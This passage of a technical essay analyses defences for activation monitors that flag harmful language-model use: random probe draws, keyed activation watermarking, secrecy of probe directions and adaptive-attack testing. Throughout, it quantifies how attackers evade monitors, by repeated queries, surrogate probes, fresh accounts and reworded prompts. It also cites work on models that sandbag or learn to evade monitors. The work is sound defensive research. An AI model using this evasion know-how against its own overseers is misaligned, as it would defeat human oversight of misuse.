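The choice between the first two rows depends on what happens after an alarm. If the only result is a refused reply, the attacker loses nothing by trying again, and drawing a new probe each time is worse. An attack that fools only one of the five probes would then have an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries, compared with 20% if the account kept the same probe.

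An attacker may get past a randomized defence by repeating the same attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They submitted the same images repeatedly to a randomized classifier and to a version whose random choices they had fixed in advance, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right every time. The randomized classifier's accuracy fell as the submissions continued, while the fixed version's stayed level. They conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible, at least against attackers with white-box access. Their argument assumes that attackers can query easily and without risk, which is reasonable if a detected attempt is only refused, but not if it gets the account suspended.

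If an alarm leads someone to review the account, drawing a new monitor for each attempt looks better than drawing one per account. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one alarm is 89%, compared with 20% for a single draw. The reviewer may then find the earlier attempts too, but about eight of the ten harmful answers will already have gone out.

Now suppose the service suspends an account at its first alarm. The attacker gets something only if the first attempt succeeds, so the chance of that is 80% with either kind of draw. But with fresh draws, an account obtains four harmful answers on average before its suspension, while with one draw per account, four accounts in five can keep obtaining them indefinitely. If a cyberattack needs ten unflagged answers in a row, the attacker's chance of getting them is 11% with fresh draws and 80% with one draw per account.

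An attacker who can easily open new accounts gets a new draw with each one, which removes most of the benefit of fixing the draw for each account. A developer could also tie the draw to the exact text of the prompt, so that resending the prompt always selects the same probe, but an attacker could then get another draw by changing one harmless word.

Suspending accounts also hurts honest users. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1%, false alarms are independent, and an active user has 1,000 conversations. Suspending accounts at the first alarm would affect 63% of such users, while waiting for the third would affect 8%. But waiting for the third alarm would let the attacker in the example get twelve harmful answers on average.

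*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) provides some evidence on this trade-off from a game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. It examined attacks that had got past a word filter, a checking model and strict instructions to the protected model. Ending a session after three flagged attempts would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players had set off alarms earlier. The rule also ended more of the honest sessions, which the researchers had assembled from prompts written to look suspicious. Each session kept the same defence throughout instead of drawing a new one for each request, and extracting a password is a narrow task. Still, the result shows that a detector can stop an attack it would otherwise miss if it has caught the same person's earlier attempts.

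### Drawing one probe or running them all

In the five-probe example, running all the probes stops the attack regardless of what happens after an alarm. The main argument for drawing one probe at random instead is that it raises fewer false alarms. If each probe has a 1% false positive rate, so does a random draw, but five probes running together need stricter thresholds to stay at 1%.

With those thresholds, the one probe that detected the attack may sometimes miss it. But choosing one probe at random would select it only one time in five, so running all five is still better if it catches the attack more than 20% of the time at its stricter threshold.

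Honest users may prefer the random draw. If a biologist's ordinary question sets off one of the five probes, a monitor that runs them all will block it every time. A monitor that draws one probe at random for each request will block it one time in five, and if that happens, sending it again will probably work.

Running one randomly drawn probe instead of all of them saves very little compute. If a linear probe uses, for illustration, 0.1% of the main model's compute, five probes add only 0.5%. The saving is much larger for text classifiers. If each classifier adds 25%, running all five would add 125%, more than doubling the service's total compute.

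Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments suggest that random selection can save compute without reducing protection. On a standard set of small images, they compared four classifiers trained for random selection with four trained to work together. Under attack, the random system classified 52.13% of images correctly, compared with 52.15% for the joint system, and used a quarter of the compute. A single classifier scored 48.72%.

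A random draw can also decide which conversations get an expensive check. OpenAI's internal monitoring sends a reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag. If an attack always evades the probes but the reviewer would recognise it, the chance that at least one of 50 uses is reviewed is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Reviewing all the unflagged traffic would catch the first use but require 20 times as many reviews. This seems the strongest case for randomization in monitoring, because the random reviews add to the probes without replacing any of them.

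Drawing several probes at once is a compromise. In the example, drawing two different probes out of five reduces the attack's chance of passing from 80% to 60%, and drawing three reduces it to 40%. If the pool is large and the attack fools a share ρ of it, the chance of evading m independent draws is

ρᵐ

With ρ = 0.8, ten draws leave the attacker an 11% chance of evading detection. *ProbeID* (2026) uses the same formula to check whether a software tool offered to an AI agent is genuine, by sending the tool randomly chosen test requests. The guarantee holds only if the impostor must prepare before the draw and cannot cover the whole pool. When the checker used a fixed set of requests that the impostor had already seen, it detected nothing, however many requests it sent. A pool of similar probes would have much the same weakness, because an attack that fools all of them makes ρ equal to 1.

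Randomness might also limit what outsiders can learn by querying the monitor. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes random feedback to mislead attackers trying to map a detector from its outputs. But an attacker can average out the randomness by repeating a query. Twenty-five repeats are enough to estimate a prompt's chance of passing with a standard error of at most ten percentage points. The defence therefore slows the attacker, which is useful if repeated alarms get the account suspended. Randomly assigning one probe to each account may conceal more, because querying from a single account reveals nothing about the other four probes.

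### The record of randomized image classifiers

By 2018, researchers had proposed image classifiers that randomly resized each image, or switched off random parts of the network, before classifying it. Attackers usually alter an image in many small steps, checking each time which change helps most. Randomness made those checks noisy, so standard attacks failed and the defences looked strong.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this strength disappeared when the attacker planned for the average over the random choices. (The gradients in the title are the directions an attacker follows when altering an image, and are unrelated to obfuscated activations.) The designers of random resizing had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and had dismissed planning for many more of the random choices as computationally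 impossible. The new attack reduced accuracy to zero, even when the same altered image had to fool the classifier in all ten of ten random draws.

A language model might learn to evade a randomized monitor during its own training without any planning. Training goes through many random draws of the monitor, so it should favour behaviour that evades the monitor on average.

Random mixtures of whole classifiers had a similar setback. *Randomization matters* presented a mixture of two classifiers that seemed to improve accuracy under attack by about 15 percentage points. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that a better-suited test removed the gain and left the mixture weaker than one well-trained classifier. Their 2023 paper explains that the second classifier contributed nothing when it was drawn, because attackers could fool it on every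 image. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained all the members to resist attack, mixtures of four or five gained roughly three to five points over a single classifier.

Randomized defences may work mostly for reasons other than their randomness. Lucas and colleagues attacked three of them, both as designed and with the random choices fixed in advance. Two resisted about as well with fixed choices. The third adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but rotating through three fixed patterns worked as well as fresh noise. In all three defences, most of the protection evidently came from the averaging or the cleaning.

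Randomized smoothing, one of the defences they tested, does come with a mathematical guarantee. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the image makes little difference to the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it can't move many votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. With two possible answers, it is

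r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and 84% of the copies get the winning answer, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, and no change shorter than about 0.5 can reverse the result.

The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its brightness values. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 49% of images correctly with a guarantee that no change shorter than 0.5 would alter the label. This guarantee covers only very small changes. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

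Randomized smoothing is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness. The original work used 100 noisy copies for each prediction. Doing the same with noisy copies of a prompt would mean running the language model 100 times.

Adding the noise to the activations instead would be cheap, but it does nothing for a linear probe. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so with enough copies the majority agrees with the original decision. A linear probe already has a guarantee of the same kind without any randomness, because an activation has to move a distance of at least

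(score − threshold) / (length of w)

before the alarm stops. In the three-number example near the start, the score was 2, the threshold 1 and the length of w about 2.29, which gives a distance of 0.44. The difficulty is that an attacker who rewrites a prompt doesn't have to keep the change that small. A guarantee against short moves says nothing about a new wording that takes the activation somewhere else entirely.

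No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have evaluated an activation monitor that makes a fresh random choice against attackers who know that it does so. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies probes under a different kind of randomness, the accidental numerical differences between runs of the same model. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) describes a 2023 defence that chose at random among several language models and reduced the attack success rate from 37.5% to 0%. That defence randomized the model that answers rather than the monitor. Given the experience with image classifiers, the 0% result is also little evidence of robustness unless the attacks were designed for the whole mixture of models.

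Bailey and colleagues' results on fixed monitors suggest that choosing randomly between a linear probe and a neural-network probe would probably help little, because the two failed together. Choosing randomly between a prompt probe and an anomaly detector might not help much either, because an attacker who knew about the random choice would target the detector and could fool both.

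## Keeping the monitor's direction secret

A monitor that makes a new random choice for every request gives a patient attacker many chances to get a favorable one. The developer can instead make one random choice before launch and keep it secret. This protection lasts only if outsiders can't work out the secret and the developer can easily replace it if it leaks.

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume that the attacker knows the whole method, and rely only on keeping a key secret. They do this because too many people have to know the method for it to stay secret, and because it is easier to replace a leaked key with another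 random number than to design a new method.

The methods behind activation monitors are largely public already, but a developer can still try to hide the direction that the monitor measures.

### Why withholding a trained probe is weak secrecy

The model and the labelled examples determine a trained probe's weights, so someone with a similar model and similar examples can calculate similar weights without seeing the developer's probe.

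This is easiest for the simplest probe, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, which, as Bajwa and Poesio note, requires no learning. Two people who use the same texts and the same layer get exactly the same direction. If they use different texts, their averages differ by chance. Suppose the true averages are a distance D apart, and each of the d numbers in an activation varies independently within each class with standard deviation σ. If each person has n harmful and n harmless texts, the cosine similarity of their probes is about

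D² / (D² + 2dσ²/n)

With d = 4,096 and D = 5σ, this gives 0.23 for 100 texts of each kind, 0.75 for 1,000 and 0.97 for 10,000. The attacker's copy gets closer to the original as both sides have more data.

Measured similarities between directions vary a lot. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.81 between the harmful-behaviour directions of two separately fine-tuned models. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained probes on separate sets of 500 responses from a small model and found an average cosine of only 0.25. That is still far above chance, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

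A low cosine between a surrogate probe and the real one protects the developer less than it seems to. With a cosine of 0.25, an attacker who could move an activation freely would lower the real probe's score by only 0.25 for each unit moved against the surrogate. But an attacker who writes prompts looks for wording that makes the whole response appear harmless, and probes with quite different weights can score such a response similarly. In Wehner and Fritz's experiments, two separately trained groups of probes had ranking accuracies of 97.4% and 95.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, so they were evidently detecting much the same thing.

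The attacker may not need the same version of the model. To test whether auditors could reuse their probes, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harmfulness probes on four open base models, using 450 prompts, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat version and a version trained to reason. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82), but ranking accuracy changed by no more than 2.7 percentage points on the main benchmark, and most of the changes were small gains. If a company hosts a private version of an open model, the public model is therefore probably good enough for an attacker to build a surrogate.

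The threshold is harder to copy. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. An attacker who doesn't know the real threshold has to aim for a score that may be lower than necessary.

Probes are also harder to imitate when nobody outside the company has the weights of the model or a closely related one. Tsatsos cites earlier work at Anthropic in which detection directions transferred between models built on the same base model but not between models built on different ones. When the weights are secret, though, that secrecy provides the protection, and keeping the probe secret as well adds little.

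### Random directions

A random direction doesn't depend on any data, so collecting more harmful text doesn't help an attacker find it. It will also be nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the attacker guesses.

To draw one, a computer picks d numbers from a normal distribution and treats them as a vector. The cosine similarity between this vector and any fixed direction is zero on average and typically differs from zero by about

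1/√d

To see why, we can rescale the random vector to length 1. The squares of its d coordinates then add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√d. The choice of axes doesn't affect a random direction, so we can make the fixed direction the first axis. The cosine is then the random vector's first coordinate.

In three dimensions, the cosine between a random guess and the monitor's direction is typically 0.58, so the guess is often fairly close. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose vectors have 3,584 numbers, the typical cosine is 0.017, an angle of about 89°. The chance that a random guess has a cosine above 0.1 is about one in a billion. Moving an activation a distance of 1 along a typical guess would change the monitor's score by less than 0.02.

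A random direction has the drawback of being unrelated to harm, so a monitor that measured it in an ordinary model would give harmful and harmless responses similar scores. The developer therefore has to change the model so that the two kinds of response produce different activations along the secret direction.

### How activation watermarking works

*Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), the source of the keyed monitor mentioned earlier, does this by fine-tuning the model. A watermark is usually a hidden statistical pattern in generated text that only someone with the key can detect. Here the pattern is in the activations and marks harmful responses.

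The key is a random seed, k. For each chosen layer ℓ, a computer uses the seed to draw a random direction w_ℓ, and anyone who has the seed can regenerate it. The similarity between the activations at token t and the key is

c_t = sum over layers of (h·w) / (|h| |w|)

where h is the activation at that token and layer, w is the layer's secret direction, and the bars mean length. Suppose there is one layer, activations have only three numbers, and w = (1, 2, 2). The activation (2, 1, 2) gives c = 8/(3 × 3) = 0.89, while (2, 1, −2) gives 0. The cosine depends only on which way the activation points, so making an activation longer or shorter has no effect.

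The researchers then fine-tune the model on responses labelled harmful or harmless. In each harmful response, a streaming text classifier marks the first harmful token, and training ignores everything before it. Otherwise the model might learn to attach the signal to polite openings that harmless answers share. A weight r_t rises steadily from 0 at the start of the marked stretch to 1 at the end, so that the later, more explicit tokens count most. The loss is

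harmful response: sum over tokens of (KL_t − λ·r_t·c_t)

harmless response: sum over tokens of (KL_t + λ·r_t·c_t)

KL_t measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. With λ = 5, a token with r = 0.8, c = 0.5 and KL = 0.3 adds 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 to the loss in a harmful response and 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 in a harmless one. Training reduces the loss, so it turns harmful activations toward the secret direction and harmless ones away from it, while the KL term keeps the model's behaviour close to the original. Taken literally, the second formula rewards harmless activations for pointing opposite to the secret direction, though the researchers also describe the aim as making them perpendicular to it.

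To check a response, the monitor computes c_t for each token and takes a weighted average:

score = (v_1·c_1 + … + v_n·c_n) / (v_1 + … + v_n)

Here v_t is the weight of token t. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, which the developer sets using harmless responses. This takes about as much compute as a linear probe, but averaging over the whole response can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage.

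Aremu and colleagues trained 72 versions with different settings on Qwen2.5-7B. Rising weights worked better than equal ones, and the best versions used a late layer, a moderate λ of 5 and a low learning rate, which limited the damage to the model's other abilities. They judged these settings partly on the jailbreak families used in their main results, so those results may look slightly better than they should.

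The text classifier that marks the harmful tokens also limits what the model can learn. The researchers compare their method to transferring a text monitor into the model's activations, and they acknowledge that the result may share the classifier's blind spots.

### Attackers who don't have the key

The researchers compared the keyed monitor with an ordinary probe and two public text classifiers, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard. They set every threshold to give a 1% false positive rate and counted only prompts that led to a harmful answer.

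The table shows how often one kind of attack evaded the monitor when the attackers ignored it and when they could practise on a surrogate but had no access to the real monitor or its key.

| Monitor | Attackers who ignored the monitor | Attackers with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Two text classifiers | 88% and 90% | 79% and 85% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Keyed monitor | 68% | 37% ± 11 points |

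The right-hand column is the main evidence for the method. Practising on a surrogate made attackers much more successful against the ordinary probe, as expected if trained probes resemble one another. They evaded the keyed monitor far less often than they evaded any of the alternatives.

But 37% can't be the keyed monitor's worst case, because attackers who ignored the monitor did better, at 68%. An attacker who knows the design can always use that simpler attack, so they should manage at least 68%, and any benefit from the surrogate would add to that. If we take the worse of the two results for each monitor, the keyed monitor is still the best of the four, but its lead over the better text classifier is about 20 points instead of more than 40.

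Preparation unexpectedly made the attackers less successful. Perhaps they selected prompts that suited accidental features of the surrogate's key, or that drew more openly harmful answers, which the watermark marks more strongly. The second explanation would matter in practice, since an attacker may accept a higher risk of detection in return for a more useful answer. Evasion rates that count only harmful answers don't measure how useful those answers are.

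On three other families of jailbreaks, also made without regard to the monitor, the keyed monitor missed 46%, 67% and 34% of attempts, while the ordinary probe missed 33%, 86% and 62%. The ordinary probe did better on the first family and clearly worse on the other two, and it let through fewer ordinary harmful requests. A separate calibration in the same paper put the keyed monitor's recall on the second family at 21%, not the 33% implied here, so small differences between monitors probably don't mean much.

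### What happens when the key changes

For each of four keys, the researchers also prepared prompts using that key's monitor and then tried them on the monitors for the other keys. Evasion on the matching monitor was 100% because they kept only prompts that had evaded it. On the other monitors, it ranged from 24% to 59%. They used only 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per key, so the figures for individual pairs of keys are rough.

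This range is hard to explain by direction alone, since four random directions are almost perpendicular to one another. The model also has to recognise a response as harmful before it can turn the activations toward the key. Some responses trigger that recognition only weakly, so they produce a weak signal whichever key the developer has chosen. Aremu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the evasions that carried over.

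Someone without the key to a good cipher can do little better than guess, but attackers without the monitor's key still evaded it in a large share of cases. Much of the monitor's security therefore depends on how well the model has learned to recognise harm. The researchers say they have no mathematical guarantee and can't rule out a stronger attack.

In another test, attackers who had prepared their prompts on a different model, Mistral-7B, succeeded in 0.2% to 13.2% of cases. These rates may be low partly because some prompts no longer drew a harmful answer from the target model. The test probably measures the effect of having the wrong model more than the effect of having the wrong key.

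The watermark also reduced some of the model's abilities. Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell from 84.2% to 77.1%, and on harder ones from 22.4% to 19.8%. Its instruction-following score fell by two points. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points, and two of them improved. The researchers suggest that small changes to the activations can disrupt calculations with many steps. A 14-billion-parameter version lost only half a point on instruction following, but the smaller model's largest loss was on school-level mathematics.

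The method did well in a narrower test with several directions. The researchers taught a model private facts about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate secret direction. The monitor computed the response's average similarity to each direction and flagged the response if the highest similarity was above a threshold. It also identified the person from the best-matching direction, with about 80% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Recall was also about 80% at a reported false positive rate of one in 10,000, although measuring such a low rate reliably takes a very large number of harmless prompts. Recognising that a model is repeating a particular memorised fact is probably much easier than recognising harm in general.

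### Attackers with more access

In these tests, attackers could send the model unlimited prompts but never learned whether the monitor had flagged any of them. Aremu and colleagues also did not test how well an attacker who had the key could evade the monitor. The 100% evasion rate on matching keys doesn't answer this, because it doesn't measure how hard the prompts were to find or how many requests they covered.

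The fine-tuned weights must stay as secret as the key. Training makes the key's direction a strong sign of harm, so anyone with the weights could probably find a similar direction by training an ordinary probe on the model's activations. The method therefore can't be used in its simplest form on a model whose weights anyone can download. It could still suit a company that takes a public model, watermarks a private copy and sells access to it. The researchers acknowledge that the leading companies' models may already give attackers some of the same uncertainty, because nobody outside can inspect their weights.

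A secret probe also offers less protection if the model itself has learned to evade monitors. An outside attacker usually designs prompts around a particular monitor or an imitation of it, and secrecy makes the imitation less accurate. But a model that has learned to weaken the usual signs of harm throughout its activations doesn't need to know which probe the developer uses. *Neural Chameleons* found that such a model can evade monitors that weren't used in its training. A random key might remove some of these shared signs, but it works only if the model keeps producing the watermark when it behaves harmfully, and later training could teach the model to stop producing it.

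### How the secret wears away

Every visible refusal gives the attacker the monitor's verdict on one prompt. A collection of prompts that got through may be all the attacker needs, even without recovering the secret direction.

KIDS, a 2010 system for detecting attacks on computer networks, used a secret key to calculate how abnormal each piece of traffic was. Researchers later showed that an attacker who received feedback from the system could recover the key with only a small number of queries.

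*Randomized anagram revisited* reports a similar result for another network detector, Anagram, which used a secret mask to decide how it processed each packet. Attackers could recover the mask after briefly interacting with the detector, and could then evade it more easily than if it had used no secret. These detectors were very different from activation monitors, so we can't infer how many queries a watermark would survive. But the results show that a leaked key can leave the defender worse off than with no secret, and that a test in which attackers receive no feedback misses the main weakness of this kind of design.

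People with access to the directions can also leak them. The servers that run the monitor need the directions, and some engineers need them to set thresholds and investigate errors. A seed is only a few bytes long, so it is easier to guard than a whole design. It is also very easy to copy, and the developer may not find out that someone has taken it.

Many current safeguards show users their verdicts. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the user receives a notice and a less capable model handles the request instead. Anthropic also describes similar fallbacks and blocks for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Users need to know why the model has changed, but the notice also tells attackers that the classifier blocked their request.

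A developer can make this information less useful by leaving a wide safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds the edge of the blocked region may therefore learn only how to get an answer to a harmless question. However, honest users see more refusals during ordinary work.

### Silent logging, delayed action and new keys

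The monitor reveals much less if it records alarms without changing the answer, because an attacker then sees no verdicts to learn from. Aremu and colleagues designed the watermark for this use, to detect misuse and investigate it later. The attacker still receives the harmful answer, though, so silent logging works better against misuse that takes many steps, where the developer can still intervene, than against requests where a single answer does the damage.

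Delaying the response to flagged prompts reveals less about the monitor but gives attackers more time. If the service refuses flagged prompts at once, an attacker who sends 100 prompts learns the monitor's verdict on each one. If it instead suspends the account after all 100, the attacker learns only that at least one was flagged, assuming that nothing else could have caused the suspension. By then, though, the attacker has had 100 chances to get a harmful answer.

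Facebook's engineers faced the same choice with spam and phishing. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the contest as a cycle of four phases: the attack runs undetected, the company prepares a response, the response works, and the attacker adapts. The engineers tried to prolong the third phase by hiding the response. For example, a suspected phishing account could still see its own messages, but nobody else could. They prolonged the fourth by relying on features that are harder for attackers to change, such as internet addresses instead of wording.

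A language model service can't easily copy the phishing example. The harm is often in the answer itself, so the attacker will notice if the service withholds it. The service could secretly give a worse answer, but honest users who trigger false alarms would get worse answers too.

Delay also let attacks spread at Facebook. In one phishing attack that Stein and colleagues describe, the volume grew rapidly until the system detected it in the eighth hour. They argue that responding quickly with a 2% false positive rate can be better than responding a day later with a 1% rate, if the attack has spread from 1,000 users to 100,000 in the meantime.

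A developer could let one detector block answers while a separate keyed monitor silently records alarms for later review. Attackers would learn about the first detector from its refusals but get no direct feedback on the keyed monitor. Anthropic already pairs visible blocks with later analysis of misuse patterns, though it doesn't say that the analysis uses a keyed monitor. The separation works only if the keyed monitor catches attacks that get past the first detector.

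Replacing the key, the remedy under Kerckhoffs's principle, is much less convenient here than in encryption, because each new key is a random direction that the model must be fine-tuned to use. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took about four hours on one graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a model 100 times as large would need about 400 hours, which is still small compared with its original training. The work that follows is probably the greater burden, since the developer has to set a new threshold, check that the model has kept its abilities, repeat the safety tests and deploy the new version.

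Some of the attacker's old prompts would also still work against a new key, as the four-key test showed. By contrast, an ordinary probe takes very little compute to retrain, because the model stays the same, but the replacement tends to resemble the original.

The test with 20 fictional people suggests that a developer might be able to train several spare keys into one model and switch between them. However, each direction in that test marked a different secret, and no test used several keys for the same kind of harm. More keys might also do more damage to the model's other abilities.

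### The case against hidden monitoring

Aremu and colleagues warn that hidden monitoring raises questions of accountability. A company could use it to enforce rules that users would dispute if they knew about them, and without clear disclosure it could become surveillance. They regard the watermark as one part of a system that also needs transparency, due process and oversight.

An episode in June 2026 showed how users may react. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against requests for help developing the most advanced AI models. The safeguard made answers less effective without notifying the user, unlike the visible restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

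Anthropic changed the policy within days. According to a second Fortune report (2026), flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would be given a reason. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change in a blog post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

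An honest researcher who receives a secretly weakened answer may waste days looking for a mistake that isn't there. A false alarm that is only logged does no immediate harm, but it can do harm later if the company suspends the account or passes the conversation to the authorities.

Without revealing the monitor's direction, a company could publish its monitoring method and the kinds of misuse it covers, let independent auditors measure the false alarm rate, and offer an appeal before taking action against an account. But users still couldn't challenge an alarm that is only logged, and telling them about it would give attackers the same information.

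## Testing a hardened monitor against attackers who adapt

Testing a monitor on known attacks shows how well it handles ordinary misuse. To find out whether it withstands an attacker who has studied it, researchers have to study the monitor and design attacks against it themselves, which is much harder to do well.

The usual standard comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially weakened every one, though nearly all had already faced attacks meant to be adaptive. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Surviving a collection of old attacks is therefore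 only a basic check, even if those attacks were adaptive when they were new.

Language model defences have had a similar history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. Stronger adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. None of these defences was an activation monitor. But JBShield, a detector that reads activations, had reported 0% attack success in some settings, and *Revisiting JBShield* found that a better-aimed attack succeeded 46% of the time on average.

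Fixed tests can also rank defences wrongly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With one model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some of the defences that looked best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

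### Designing the attack

Athalye and colleagues require that an adaptive attack be designed after the defence is fully specified. The attacker should know even details such as how the developer sets the threshold. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, the attacker follows the defender's calibration procedure exactly, using 200 harmless examples. If the developer then changes the monitor to fix a weakness, the old result no longer applies, so someone has to design a new attack for the changed monitor.

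The attack should target the whole system, because results for separate parts can be misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured six safeguards one at a time and predicted that 47% of attacks would get past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The strongest single safeguard let through 65%, so combining all six lowered the attack success rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18.

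A good test also includes attacks that don't try to evade the monitor. Many real attackers know nothing about it, and these simpler attacks can be stronger than adaptive ones, as was the case against the keyed monitor.

Athalye and colleagues suggest combining several attacks by taking the best attack for each case instead of the attack with the best average. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40% of harmful requests. The best average is then 40%, but an attacker who can use both will succeed on anywhere from 40% of requests, if the two attacks succeed on the same ones, to 80%, if there is no overlap.

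### Fixing the false positive rate

Researchers should set the threshold before running any attacks, using harmless data not used elsewhere in the test. Otherwise they can lower it until the monitor catches the attacks, and the extra false alarms may go unnoticed. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* describes setting the threshold once per key and keeping it for every attack. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on prompts of a different kind from those in the final test, as a developer must do in practice.

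The harmless data has to be large enough to estimate the monitor's false positive rate precisely. Suppose a developer has 200 harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that two of them, or 1%, raise an alarm. The 95% confidence interval for the true false positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. With 20,000 conversations and 200 alarms, it runs from about 0.9% to 1.1%.

The data used to measure false alarms also has to resemble the harmless cases that are hard for the monitor to classify. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe to block 1% of ordinary instructions, then tested it on harmless prompts written to parallel the harmful ones. The system refused 26% of these with the probe and 8% without it.

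A probe can score very well while detecting the wrong thing if the test lacks suitable harmless cases. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for models that deliberately do badly on evaluations in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*. They fine-tuned models to behave this way and trained probes to distinguish them from the original model. The probes worked almost perfectly, but they also flagged about 99% of examples from models with harmless fine-tuning, because they had learned to recognise fine-tuning rather than deliberate failure.

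The researchers then trained probes against harmless fine-tuned models. They had decided beforehand that a probe would succeed if it ranked cases accurately, with a false positive rate of at most 10%, on at least four of five new training runs. The best version failed because it met these criteria on only two runs.

### Confirming that the attack did harm

Evading the monitor counts as a successful attack only if the model's answer is harmful, so testers need to check the answers under the same conditions in which they score the monitor. Soopal and colleagues had eight models that failed on purpose under one set of instructions but not under the instructions used to test the detectors. A detector that raised no alarm under the test instructions would have been correct, but a tester who didn't check the models' answers under those instructions would have counted eight missed attacks.

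Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and these judgments are unreliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader classified 167 of the 240 as harmful, and counting all the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by seven to nine points for most of the safeguards. In 4.7% of cases, the first grader changed its decision on whether an attack had succeeded when it judged the same text again. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge, and considered 494 harmful, while the automated graders classified 402 as harmful.

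A grader can also count a failed attack as a success, if the attack exploits the grader and produces an answer that only looks harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

### Two ways to count success

The evasion rate among harmful responses can be much higher than the end-to-end success rate in the same test. In the watermarking experiment, an attacker used four practice monitors, each with its own key, to develop prompts that were then tested on a fifth monitor whose key the attacker didn't have. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 produced harmful answers and evaded all four practice monitors. Six of those 16, or 0.6% of all candidates, also evaded the fifth.

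| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion among prompts that passed the attacker's filter | 6/16 | 37.5% | 18% to 61% |
| End-to-end success among all candidates | 6/1,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.3% |

The two figures are related by

end-to-end success = share passing the filter × evasion among those that pass

which here is 1.6% × 37.5% = 0.6%.

The 0.6% figure may greatly overstate how safe the monitor is. The attacker can discard the 984 candidates that failed the filter, without risking an alarm, and send only the 16 that passed. More than a third of those evade the fifth monitor. A better search could also raise the end-to-end success rate without any change in the monitor. If 16% of candidates passed the filter instead of 1.6%, and the same share of them evaded the fifth monitor, the end-to-end success rate would be 6%.

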